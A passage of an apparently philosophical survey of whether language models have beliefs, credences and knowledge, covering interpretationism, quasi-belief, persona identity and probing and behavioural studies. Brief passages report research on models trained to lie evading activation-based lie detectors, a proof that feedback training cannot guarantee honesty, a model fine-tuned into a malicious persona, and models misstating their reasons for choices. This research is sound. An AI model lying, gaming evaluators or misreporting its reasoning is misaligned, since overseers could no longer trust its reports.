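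Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationism would also allow GPT-4 to have intended "Marion Starlight" as a name for Robespierre, if that is the best explanation of its text. They stress that this would not make GPT-4 conscious or intelligent, since even very simple creatures can have beliefs on this view. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. An interpretationist could reply that a system has beliefs only if attributing them predicts its behaviour better than a simpler description would. This requirement would probably exclude thermostats but not chatbots.

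A bigger problem is that slightly rewording a question can change a model's answer. A rational agent that wanted to be honest and believed the answer was cobalt would not say "iron" to the next person who asked. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One reply they consider is that each conversation produces a different agent. On this view, if a model writes poetry with you on Monday and plays chess with you on Tuesday, the agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry.

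If we used this reply to posit a new agent for every answer, we could fit beliefs to any behaviour, and those beliefs would predict nothing. Goldstein and Lederman therefore look for agents with fairly simple and coherent beliefs, without dividing the system too finely. The problem may also be shrinking, since Smolin and Wilder found that a single inferred degree of belief was enough to predict most of the strongest models' answers to 16 differently worded prompts.

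### Superficialism

Schwitzgebel calls a theory of belief "superficial" if it ignores a believer's deep architecture. Interpretationism is superficial in this sense, and so is his own theory, which treats a belief as a pattern of dispositions. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will say so if asked and avoid buying a pair. If she sees a friend wearing them, she will feel revolted and think less of his taste. The pattern allows exceptions, so she can still have the belief if she keeps quiet because her friend is proud of his new clothes.

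He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act and react as extraverts do, and any creature with the same tendencies would be an extravert, whatever its brain was like. Similarly, if an alien recoiled from plaid dungarees, refused to wear them and judged people who did, most of us would say it found them hideous, however different it was inside. We care what others believe because we want to know what they will do, feel and infer.

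Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that a scientific account of belief has to describe the underlying architecture. Schwitzgebel replies that such an account would describe humans, or perhaps mammals, and could exclude an alien or an AI system just because it was built differently. But if only outward behaviour mattered, superficialists would have to accept that Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up stored replies, could have beliefs about anything it could discuss.

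### Does belief require consciousness?

Schwitzgebel would not count Block's machine as a full believer, because he includes conscious experience among the relevant dispositions. An entity that behaved just like a believer but experienced nothing would be at best an in-between case. On this view, we can't settle whether a model fully believes anything until we settle whether it is conscious. Schwitzgebel expects experts to disagree about that for a long time.

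*AI Wellbeing* (2025) questions whether belief requires experience, noting that Schwitzgebel gives no argument that this requirement explains more than a theory based on behaviour and cognition alone. His reason for it is mainly practical. When we say what someone believes, we also want to describe their inner life, and we would hesitate to say that someone believed a claim they asserted while inwardly thinking the opposite. This example shows that contrary experiences count against belief, but not that a system without any experiences has no beliefs. Schwitzgebel accepts that people's intuitions about such systems probably differ.

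*Deflating Deflationism* treats belief as a mental state with modest requirements. On that view, the fact that people ordinarily attribute beliefs to chatbots gives us some reason to think chatbots have them, though further evidence could outweigh it. The paper recommends more caution about attributing consciousness. These positions make sense together only if belief doesn't require consciousness.

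To let people discuss AI systems without waiting for an answer, Schwitzgebel introduces "belief*", pronounced "belief-star", which leaves consciousness out. A language model believes* a claim if:

- it consistently states the claim when someone asks about it;
- it often uses the claim in other answers where it is relevant;
- it rarely denies the claim, professes ignorance of it or denies its obvious consequences;
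- it commonly draws straightforward conclusions from it;
- it keeps to all this fairly steadily until it meets contrary evidence.

By these standards, the models of early 2025 believed* that Paris is the capital of France. They had no belief* about manganese and cobalt, or about whether waffles are better than eggs, since ChatGPT 4.5 kept changing its answer to that last question. No sharp boundary separates a belief* from wavering answers, and Schwitzgebel recommends using the term wherever it is good enough for the purpose.

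He expects the asterisk to disappear from everyday speech. Suppose a nursing robot knows which drawer holds a patient's pills, and someone moves them while it is away. When it returns, goes to the old drawer and asks who moved the pills, people will say it believed they were still there. After enough cases like this, whether the robot "really" believes anything may seem like a philosopher's quibble.

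### Contact with the world

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London urges more caution about the word "believes". He accepts that people harmlessly say things like "my phone thinks we're in the car park", but he warns that chatbots behave so much like people that we can forget how differently they work. He compares Alice's conversations with Bob, a person, and BOT, an imaginary system based on a language model. Bob and BOT can give the same answer, but BOT produces it by predicting which words are likely to follow the question.

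In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that his earlier argument was about how to use words, not about what belief ultimately is. Some readers took him to mean that a language model is just a predictor and so cannot have beliefs, but he rejects that reading. He does find it misleading to speak of the beliefs of a language model by itself, because it is completely passive until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot.

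A simple chatbot behaves, but it cannot check whether a pot across the room is full of water. Shanahan thinks that words such as "believes" were originally used for situations like checking the pot, where someone finds something out and changes what she says and does. He thinks the words become more appropriate for chatbots as developers add image inputs, web searches, the ability to run code and eventually a robot body.

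People also believe many things they cannot check, such as claims about ancient history. Shanahan could answer that people learned what belief is from cases they could check, whereas a text-only chatbot has never learned that way. His argument therefore depends on the kind of system. A coding agent that runs a test, sees it fail and rewrites its code is doing something much like looking into the pot, so his caution applies much less to the agents of 2026 than to the chatbots of 2022.

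### Role play and useful fiction

Shanahan and two colleagues suggested in 2023 that people can talk freely about a chatbot's beliefs if they think of it as playing a role. When an actor playing a doctor says that a patient has measles, the doctor in the play believes it, but the actor doesn't. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes the language model as a simulator that maintains many possible characters at once. A different prompt can bring out a different character, so it is unsurprising when the model's answers change.

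Comparing a language model to an actor playing a doctor is less helpful when we ask what the model believes. The actor is only pretending because she has beliefs of her own, which may differ from the doctor's. A model without beliefs would have nothing to contrast with the role, and if it does have beliefs, we can't learn what they are from the idea of role play.

A fictionalist treats the statement that a model believes something as a useful pretence, like the remark about the phone. But if this pretence predicts a model's behaviour as well as attributing beliefs predicts a person's, the fictionalist has to say what the person has that the model lacks. A representationalist could point to the right kind of inner state, and Schwitzgebel to conscious experience, but calling the statement a pretence doesn't explain the difference. Some fictionalists regard talk about human beliefs as a fiction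 too, so they may have no such difference to explain.

### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers avoids having to settle this dispute first by describing chatbots as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term. When a chatbot helps him with a puzzle, he can say that it quasi-desires to help and quasi-believes it has found the solution. People who disagree about whether chatbots really have beliefs can accept this description and use it to predict what the chatbot will do next.

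The drawback is that quasi-beliefs are, in his word, "cheap". A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could have quasi-desires, so the term misses what seems to set language models apart. Congdon thinks philosophers will eventually have to say whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

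Congdon also objects that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, which makes them look more like predictions about a context than a psychological state. Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" postpones the question of what more real belief would need, but it still faces the problem of instability, because a system whose answers varied enough could not be interpreted as a believer at all.

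### Who would the believer be?

If something in a chatbot has beliefs, it could be the model itself, meaning the function its weights define. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects this because a function is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts to have one coherent set of beliefs. The believer is unlikely to be a piece of hardware either. A data centre in New York may process your first message and one in Texas your second, and each chip works on many people's conversations.

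A better candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. Chalmers compares this to an online shopping cart, as *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts. You can put things in the cart and find them there later, even though no single machine has to hold it.

Chalmers prefers to say that you are talking to a virtual entity tied to a thread of memory, rather than to a single virtual instance, because a company may switch a conversation from one model to another. He defines a thread as a series of instances, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. If a standard model answers your first question and a reasoning model answers your second, you have dealt with two virtual instances but one thread.

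The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks no one is present throughout a conversation with a chatbot. He imagines a doctor telling a patient that she will have the same doctor at every appointment, because each new doctor will receive a full transcript of the earlier appointments. The patient would reasonably disagree. Birch says that a chatbot's character is no more a lasting entity than Frodo Baggins. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) calls this a category error and argues that such characters are real. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* gives one reason to distinguish a chatbot's character from Frodo, which is that Frodo cannot answer you.

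Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch that more than a transcript connects the steps of a conversation. For each token, a model stores activations that its attention heads can use later. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 such links, from 8 heads in each of 80 layers to 100 earlier tokens. These links can carry a plan. When Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" became active before the line began, and the line ended in "rabbit". If another model had taken over after "His hunger", it would have received those words but not the plan, and might have ended the line with "habit". For this reason, Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

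This is a good argument about changes of model but a weaker one against Birch. The same weights can recompute the stored activations from the transcript, and companies often do this when a conversation moves to another server. Beckmann and Butlin accept this and describe the continuity as interrupted but not broken. Birch could still answer that only a transcript and a set of weights connect the steps.

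Beckmann and Butlin also propose two candidates based on personas. A persona is a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that post-training aims to produce. Some models have a malicious persona as well. After researchers trained one model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, it said it would invite Hitler to dinner. When a model only plays a role, such as a historical figure, its internal representations of what is true stay largely the same, but a change to the malicious persona alters them more broadly.

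Personas can also change within a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had come to describe itself as conscious. When they asked it ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then left the text unchanged but shifted the stored activations for the model's own earlier words by about 15% towards the assistant persona. After that, it called itself a "language model" all ten times.

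On the instance-persona view, the believer is the part of a virtual instance in which one persona is active, so a change of persona brings a new believer. On the model-persona view, the believer consists of the mechanisms in a model that produce one persona, wherever it appears, so the same assistant would be present in millions of conversations. One could object that a persona is only a personality, and people survive changes of personality. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod passed through his brain, but most people would say he was still the same person. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the continuity of Gage's body matters, and that a chatbot has nothing equivalent.

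### One claim, two conversations

Suppose a model is asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, and it answers "cobalt" in one conversation and "iron, not cobalt" in another. A representationalist would look at the activations. If the same representation of cobalt's position was present both times and normally guided the model's answers, the model may have believed "cobalt" throughout and made a slip in the second conversation. If the model had no such representation, it may have been guessing both times.

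An interpretationist would look at what else the model did. If it went on to use cobalt's properties in the first conversation and iron's in the second, the best explanation may be that there were two agents with different beliefs. The interpretationist could instead treat the model as a single agent with a credence, or degree of belief, between certainty and disbelief. Chalmers could describe the two conversations in the same ways, but in terms of quasi-beliefs. Schwitzgebel would need more than two answers to decide. If the model said "cobalt" in 98 of 100 conversations and used the fact correctly, it would believe* it, but not if it said "cobalt" in only 55.

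Shanahan would let us say loosely that the chatbot thought it was iron. He would have fewer reservations about saying this if the chatbot could check the periodic table and correct itself. If we treat the answers as role play, two characters disagreed and the underlying model asserted nothing.

Assuming that the answers do express beliefs, the number of believers depends on where we locate them. The contradiction could also arise within one conversation, after a change of model or persona:

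| Who believes | Two conversations, same persona | One conversation, model changes | One conversation, persona changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | One believer, who is inconsistent | Two believers | One believer, who is inconsistent |
| Virtual instance | Two believers | Two believers | One believer, who changes its mind |
| Thread | Two believers | One believer, who changes its mind | One believer, who changes its mind |
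| Instance-persona | Two believers | Two believers | Two believers |
| Model-persona | One believer, who is inconsistent | Two believers | Two believers |

Counting two believers removes the inconsistency, but it doesn't explain why the model would give the same answer about the capital of France in nearly every conversation. It would do so because the conversations share the same weights. Smolin and Wilder tested how much depends on the weights and how much on the conversation. They had two models write several separate chains of thought about the same question, such as how likely a player in a game was to secretly be the werewolf, and then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers to a question came from differences between the chains of thought. Answers given after one chain of thought usually helped to predict decisions made after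 another, but answers given after the same chain of thought as the decision generally predicted it better. An interpretationist could therefore attribute some beliefs to the model and others only to a particular conversation.

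## Do tests find beliefs in language models?

For a representationalist, a model believes that cobalt comes two places after manganese only if some internal state has that content and plays the right causal role. A model computes thousands of activations for every token, so researchers need to know how to recognise such a state. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for a belief-like state:

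| Standard | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | On subjects where the model should know the answer, the state mostly marks true statements as true | It marks "Paris is in France" as true |
| Coherence | The state treats negations, paraphrases and combinations of statements consistently | It marks "Paris is not in France" as false |
| Uniformity | The state marks truth in the same way whatever the subject | The same method reads it for cities and for numbers |
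| Use | The model relies on the state in deciding what to write | If researchers switch "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model stops recommending an umbrella for the rain |

A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and some of the standards are partly practical. A person deceived all her life would still have beliefs, though most would be false. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this, but they include accuracy because they want beliefs to help explain why models do so well, and true beliefs explain that better than false ones. They also grant that a model that tracked truth in one way for cities and in another for numbers would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would have to look for them separately in each subject. Failing the test of use is more damaging than failing the test of uniformity, because a state that made no difference to the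 output would hardly be a belief on any representationalist view.

### Probes trained on labelled statements

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann describe the experiment in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions, and fed them to OPT-6.7b, a model from Facebook. They recorded the activations at the end of each statement and trained a small network to predict from them whether the statement was true. To check that the probe had not just learned about one subject, they trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. It did well, which suggested that it had found something accurate and uniform.

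Levinstein and Herrmann got similar results with a larger model, LLaMA 30b. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, and five of the six probes did worse than guessing. Adding 550 labelled negations from another subject to the training data did not solve the problem, so whatever the probes had detected correlated with truth only in sentences without "not".

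### Searching for consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to find truth without using any labels. They took a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and made two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". If a probe reads truth, the probabilities it gives the two texts should add up to one. Writing x⁺ and x⁻ for the activations and p for the probe's output, they trained the probe to minimise

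L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is the consistency condition. A probe could satisfy it by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalises a lack of confidence. A probe that gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2 has a loss of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, while one that gives both 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one answer over the other. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. This looked like evidence that a model can represent the right answer while writing the wrong one.

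When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to simple statements and their negations in LLaMA 30b, the probes had very low loss but were right only 50–57% of the time. The lowest possible score was 50%, because researchers using this method decide afterwards which of the probe's two outputs means "true". Some probes had merely learned which sentences contained a negation.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this can happen with any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest. A probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text is perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss is zero. To show that probes learn such properties in practice, they gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews with either "Banana" or "Shed"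 added at random to the end. Probes had identified favourable reviews without the added words, but now did no better than chance, and many had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" instead.

In a more realistic version, the prompt said that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and the probes picked up Alice's opinion. This is a deeper problem than a stray word, because a model has to represent what many different people think in order to predict what they will write, and Alice's opinions can be just as consistent as the model's own beliefs, if it has any.

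### Directions for truth

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. One simple way to find it is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. In 2023 they reported that pushing activations along such a direction could make a model treat false statements as true, which is evidence of use. However, Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the direction for plain statements about cities differed from the direction for negated ones. That is some evidence against both uniformity and coherence.

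In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed that there are two directions. In simplified form, a statement's activations are

average + τg + τnd,

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and n is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g marks truth in general. The direction d marks whether the statement would be true without the "not", so "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" get the same value along it.

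This could explain why probes did worse than chance on negations. In plain statements, true and false differ along g + d, so a probe trained only on those will learn that combination. In negated statements they differ along g − d. How well the probe carries over depends on the product of the two,

(g + d) · (g − d) = |g|² − |d|²,

which is negative if d is the stronger direction. The probe will then tend to call true negations false and false ones true. On this account, the model did represent truth, and the early probes mixed it up with something else.

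### Newer probes

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against the four standards. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which supports use. Coherence was moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects, which supports uniformity. A direction found in one subject that worked in all the others would be stronger evidence, since a probe trained on many subjects may find a compromise between several directions. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard think these results fit some standard philosophical accounts of belief.

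Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, asked how beliefs hold up alongside one another. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also thinks that Oslo might be in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile. They define the stability of a belief P as

γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x),

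where x ranges over the other statements that the model does not disbelieve, and t is the lowest probability at which the model counts as believing something. To estimate Pr(P | x), they fed the model sentences of the form "Given x, P" and applied a probe. They tested 12 models with public weights, released in 2024 and 2025:

| | City locations | Medical uses of drugs | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
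| Typical stability | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Typical change needed to make the probabilities coherent | 1.5 points | 5.2 points | 6.2 points |
| Models whose less stable beliefs moved more when challenged | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The probabilities almost never satisfied the rules of coherence exactly, but small changes were usually enough to correct them. For the last row, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had equal support but different stability, challenged the model's answer three times and measured how much its confidence changed. Confidence usually changed more for the less stable belief. This connects a measurement of activations to later behaviour, although the effects were small and the margin of error included zero in 24 of the 36 comparisons. A stable belief isn't necessarily a good one, since a model might keep a mistaken answer whatever anyone told it.

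Probes work less well on models trained to hide what they believe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that detectors based on activations or output probabilities typically scored 0.81–0.85 on models prompted to lie, but only 0.50–0.65 on models trained to lie. A score of 0.5 is chance.

### "True" or "widely accepted"?

A probe trained on labelled statements learns to predict the labels, and researchers can only label statements they are sure are true or false. They can include "Paris is in France" but not "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". Nearly all the true statements they can label are also widely accepted, endorsed by scientists and easy to confirm online, so a probe that detects any of these properties will do about as well as one that detects truth. Representing what people accept would also help a model predict text, because what people accept affects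 what they write.

A consistency test can also pick out properties other than truth. The probability that a statement is both true and widely accepted and the probability that it isn't add up to one, so "true and widely accepted" passes the test that Burns and colleagues used. Stricter rules of probability would exclude some of these properties but not others. For example, "true in an imaginary world where Paris is in Spain" obeys every rule of logic and probability. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) suggests another possibility, that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge rather than truthfulness.

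Researchers can rule out some of these alternatives with statements that are widely believed but false, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If a probe classifies this as false, it probably isn't detecting whether a statement is widely believed. It might still be detecting whether experts accept it, which is harder to rule out because researchers rely on experts for their labels. Arithmetic avoids this problem because a computer can check whether a randomly chosen twelve-digit number is divisible by 7, and nobody has an opinion about it. If a model can work out the answer and a probe can detect it, the probe isn't detecting acceptance. To extend that conclusion to history or medicine, researchers would need to show uniformity, meaning that the model represents truth in the same way in those subjects.

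The same problem affects attempts to train models to report their beliefs. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. A system that learns to give whatever answer its evaluators would mark as true gets the same rewards as an honest one. The two systems give different answers only to questions that the evaluators can't check. Such training could still produce an honest system.

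### One credence behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder looked for beliefs by studying how models behave. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, the researchers asked for 16 outputs in separate prompts: one numerical probability, two ratings of how likely the event was, and 13 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

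They then supposed that a single number, z, lay behind all 16 outputs for a case. This number represents the model's credence that, say, the patient has the disease. If P is the probability that the model says yes to decision j, then

log(P / (1 − P)) = aⱼ + bⱼ log(z / (1 − z)).

Each decision has its own aⱼ and bⱼ, which are the same for every patient. Only z varies between patients. Because bⱼ is positive, a higher credence always makes "yes" more likely. Smolin and Wilder estimated aⱼ and bⱼ from some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the probability and the two ratings and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability and ratings. Neither prediction would work if a model's answers were largely unrelated to one another.

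Smolin and Wilder scored the predictions by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weaker ones. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference, so one credence per case was enough. For the best models, predictions remained accurate even when they estimated the relationship in two areas and applied it to the third. A single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other outputs together.

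Other studies have reached different results on whether larger models are more consistent. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), larger models' answers passed consistency checks more often. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) found that size alone did not make beliefs more consistent, but that further training on code and mathematics did.

A sceptic could say that the 16 answers agree because the model responds to the same obvious clues in each prompt, such as the patient's age. An interpretationist would not see this as an objection, because responding to the same evidence in the same way across many decisions is a large part of having a belief. A representationalist would ask whether one internal state produces all the answers or each prompt starts a separate calculation.

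This experiment also covered one event per case, so it shows only that a model's answers about that event fit together. It did not test whether a model's credence that a patient has both kidney disease and diabetes is no higher than its credence that the patient has kidney disease, as coherence requires.

Credences also change while a model deliberates, which is why the probabilities that Smolin and Wilder collected after separate chains of thought varied so much. The models were not prompted to give a number in their chains of thought, so they were probably forming part of their credence as they wrote, not copying a figure from their own text. This test covered only 30 cases in each area and two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. The credences of stronger models may vary less.

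### Refusing a good bet

Suppose a model says that an event has a probability of 0.6, but refuses a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one point if it doesn't. The expected value of the bet is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points.

Anyone who wants points and has a credence above one third should accept, so the refusal needs explaining. The model may not have a credence of 0.6. It may instead dislike risk, but then losing one point would have to matter to it more than one and a half times as much as winning two. Or it may have a credence but fail either to state it accurately or to decide in line with it.

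Smolin and Wilder tested for this by presenting the same choice in three ways. They told the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%, told it that missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy patient, or offered it the bet. In all three versions, the model should say "yes" if its credence is above one third. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to accept the bet than to say yes to the other versions, but the strongest models showed little difference. Even the weaker models' decisions varied with z in an orderly way, so a model that refuses the bet may have a credence but use it badly.

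Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that bets can reveal a model's credences. With people, an experimenter can pay for accurate forecasts. Someone who announces a probability x might receive 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't. A person with a credence of 0.6 expects 76 cents if she says 0.6 but only 67 cents if she says 0.9, so she does best to report her actual credence. A model can't collect the money and may not want it. This objection has less force against Smolin and Wilder, who asked whether the model would recommend accepting the bet, because a model can give good advice about points without wanting any for itself.

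### Stated reasons and actual choices

A model's choices can be orderly even if it describes them badly. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked eight versions of four fairly small models to choose between two options and name the feature that mattered most. In one set of problems, the models had to pick the drug that would give patients the best outcome after five years. Each drug was rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking it. From 400 problems, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight each model gave each feature, then used these weights to predict its choices on 100 new problems.

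Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 0.8. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is two levels better on safety, and they are otherwise equal. Efficacy adds 1 in favour of A and safety adds 1.6 in favour of B, so the model should choose B. Safety is the main reason for that choice, even though efficacy has the greater weight.

The estimated weights predicted 80.4% of choices, but the reason the model gave matched the feature that contributed most according to the weights only 61.0% of the time. Mismatches were more common when two features contributed almost equally (42.0% of cases) than when one clearly contributed most (11.0%). In 314 cases where the stated and estimated reasons differed, Freedman and Toni removed the information about one feature and asked the model again. Removing the feature with the largest estimated contribution changed the choice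 59.2% of the time, while removing the one the model had named changed it 36.0% of the time. The weights were therefore a better guide than the model's stated reasons to what had influenced its choices.

Since the prompt sets the aim, the weights can be read as rough beliefs about what helps patients. These beliefs seem to exist only in a weak form, because the same model often gave different answers when the experimenters reordered the features or repeated the question. But when a model misstates its reasons, that isn't evidence that it lacks beliefs, just as an unfaithful chain of thought doesn't rule out reasoning. Misstated reasons are a bigger problem for anyone trying to learn a model's beliefs by asking it to explain itself.

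### Measuring a credence

In 2024 the philosophers Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argued that language models may well have credences, but that the usual ways of measuring them may not be reliable. Researchers usually ask the model to state its confidence as a number, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or look at the probability the model gives to the answer's tokens.

Each of these methods can measure something other than a model's credence. When a model writes "I'm 90% sure", it may be imitating how people express confidence. How often a model repeats an answer depends on a setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens. With that setting at zero, a model that slightly favours "cobalt" over "iron" will say "cobalt" every time. The probability of a token depends on wording as well as belief. A model might be certain that a city is in the Netherlands and still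 divide its probability between "the Netherlands" and "Holland". Burns and colleagues' probes don't measure credences because their training pushes them towards extremes. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give almost none, whatever the model's actual credence is.

Stated probabilities can also be incoherent. Freedman and Toni cite their own earlier finding that the credences models report don't obey the basic rules of probability, and Smolin and Wilder cite similar results from other groups. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that an event will happen and 0.5 that it won't. Someone who used those probabilities as prices would pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, spending $1.10 to get back exactly $1.

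People's stated probabilities are incoherent too, and we don't conclude that people have no degrees of belief. Smolin and Wilder treat every answer, including the stated probability, as a noisy sign of an underlying degree of belief, which is better than relying on any single answer. This only partly addresses Keeling and Street's worry, since different prompts could share a source of error. But if a model were merely imitating confident language, we wouldn't expect its decisions to fit its stated probabilities.

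### Combining the two kinds of evidence

The best evidence from probes concerns simple, settled statements that a model can judge in one pass. For these statements, models have internal states that correlate with truth, and changing those states changes what the models write. The behavioural evidence concerns uncertain events that a model has to think about. The strongest models act much as if they had a single credence about each event. Together, these results make it reasonable to attribute belief-like states to capable models on both kinds of question. They don't show that the same internal state is involved in both, or that researchers can reliably tell what a model believes about a question they can't answer themselves.

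Researchers could combine the two in an experiment by inferring z for each patient from a model's decisions, training a probe to read z from the activations, and then changing the activations to lower it. Suppose they reduced the credence for one patient from 0.6 to 0.2. If a single state guides all the decisions, the model should refuse the bet that wins two points or loses one, and should screen the patient when the threshold is 10% but not when it is 33.3%. If only some of the answers changed, the model would probably have several separate states that usually agree. Since models form part of their credence while they write, the researchers would have to make the change after the chain of thought and check that further reasoning did not return the credence to 0.6.

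## When would a model know something rather than merely get it right?

Someone who correctly guesses that cobalt comes two places after manganese in the periodic table doesn't know that it does. Philosophers broadly agree that a lucky true belief isn't knowledge, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes Bertrand Russell, Keith Lehrer and Marshall Swain to that effect. "Cobalt has atomic number 27" is true whether a chemist, a guesser or a language model writes it, but knowledge also depends on how the speaker is connected to the fact. So even if language models have beliefs and most of those beliefs are true, they might know very little.

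The traditional name for the missing ingredient is justification. On the analysis set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, a person, S, knows a claim, p, exactly when three conditions hold:

1. the claim is true;
2. S believes it;
3. S has a justification for that belief.

In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that these conditions are not enough. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because the coins in his own pocket make it true, and he has never counted them.

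### Reliability, tracking and safety

Later accounts look at how a belief is connected to the fact. In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly produces true beliefs. Good eyesight is such a process, unlike wishful thinking. This account, known as reliabilism, is easy to apply to machines because the believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, under which an AI system can give justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as it reliably tracks it.

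It is hard to say which process produced a given answer. A model might be right about 90% of general-knowledge questions but only 60% of those about the mayors of small towns. An answer about a small town's mayor belongs to both groups, so the process that produced it could count as 90% or 60% reliable. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

Robert Nozick's account, from 1981, avoids percentages. Besides truth and belief, it requires that:

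- if p were false, S would not believe that p;
- if p were true, S would believe that p.

The second condition requires that S would still believe p if circumstances were slightly different but p were still true. A belief that meets both conditions tracks the fact. Smith fails the first condition, which philosophers call sensitivity. If he had been carrying nine coins, he would still have believed that the man who would get the job had ten.

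Nozick added that the method of forming the belief must stay the same. In his example, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would tell her he was well to spare her worry, so she would believe it anyway. She still knows that he is well, because if he were ill and she looked at him, she would notice.

A rival condition, safety, requires that the believer could not easily have been wrong using the same method. Ernest Sosa gave the example of someone who drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and believes it is now in the basement. She would believe this even if the bag had got stuck, so her belief isn't sensitive. But bags almost never get stuck, so her belief is safe, and most people would say she knows where the bag is.

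### Four true answers

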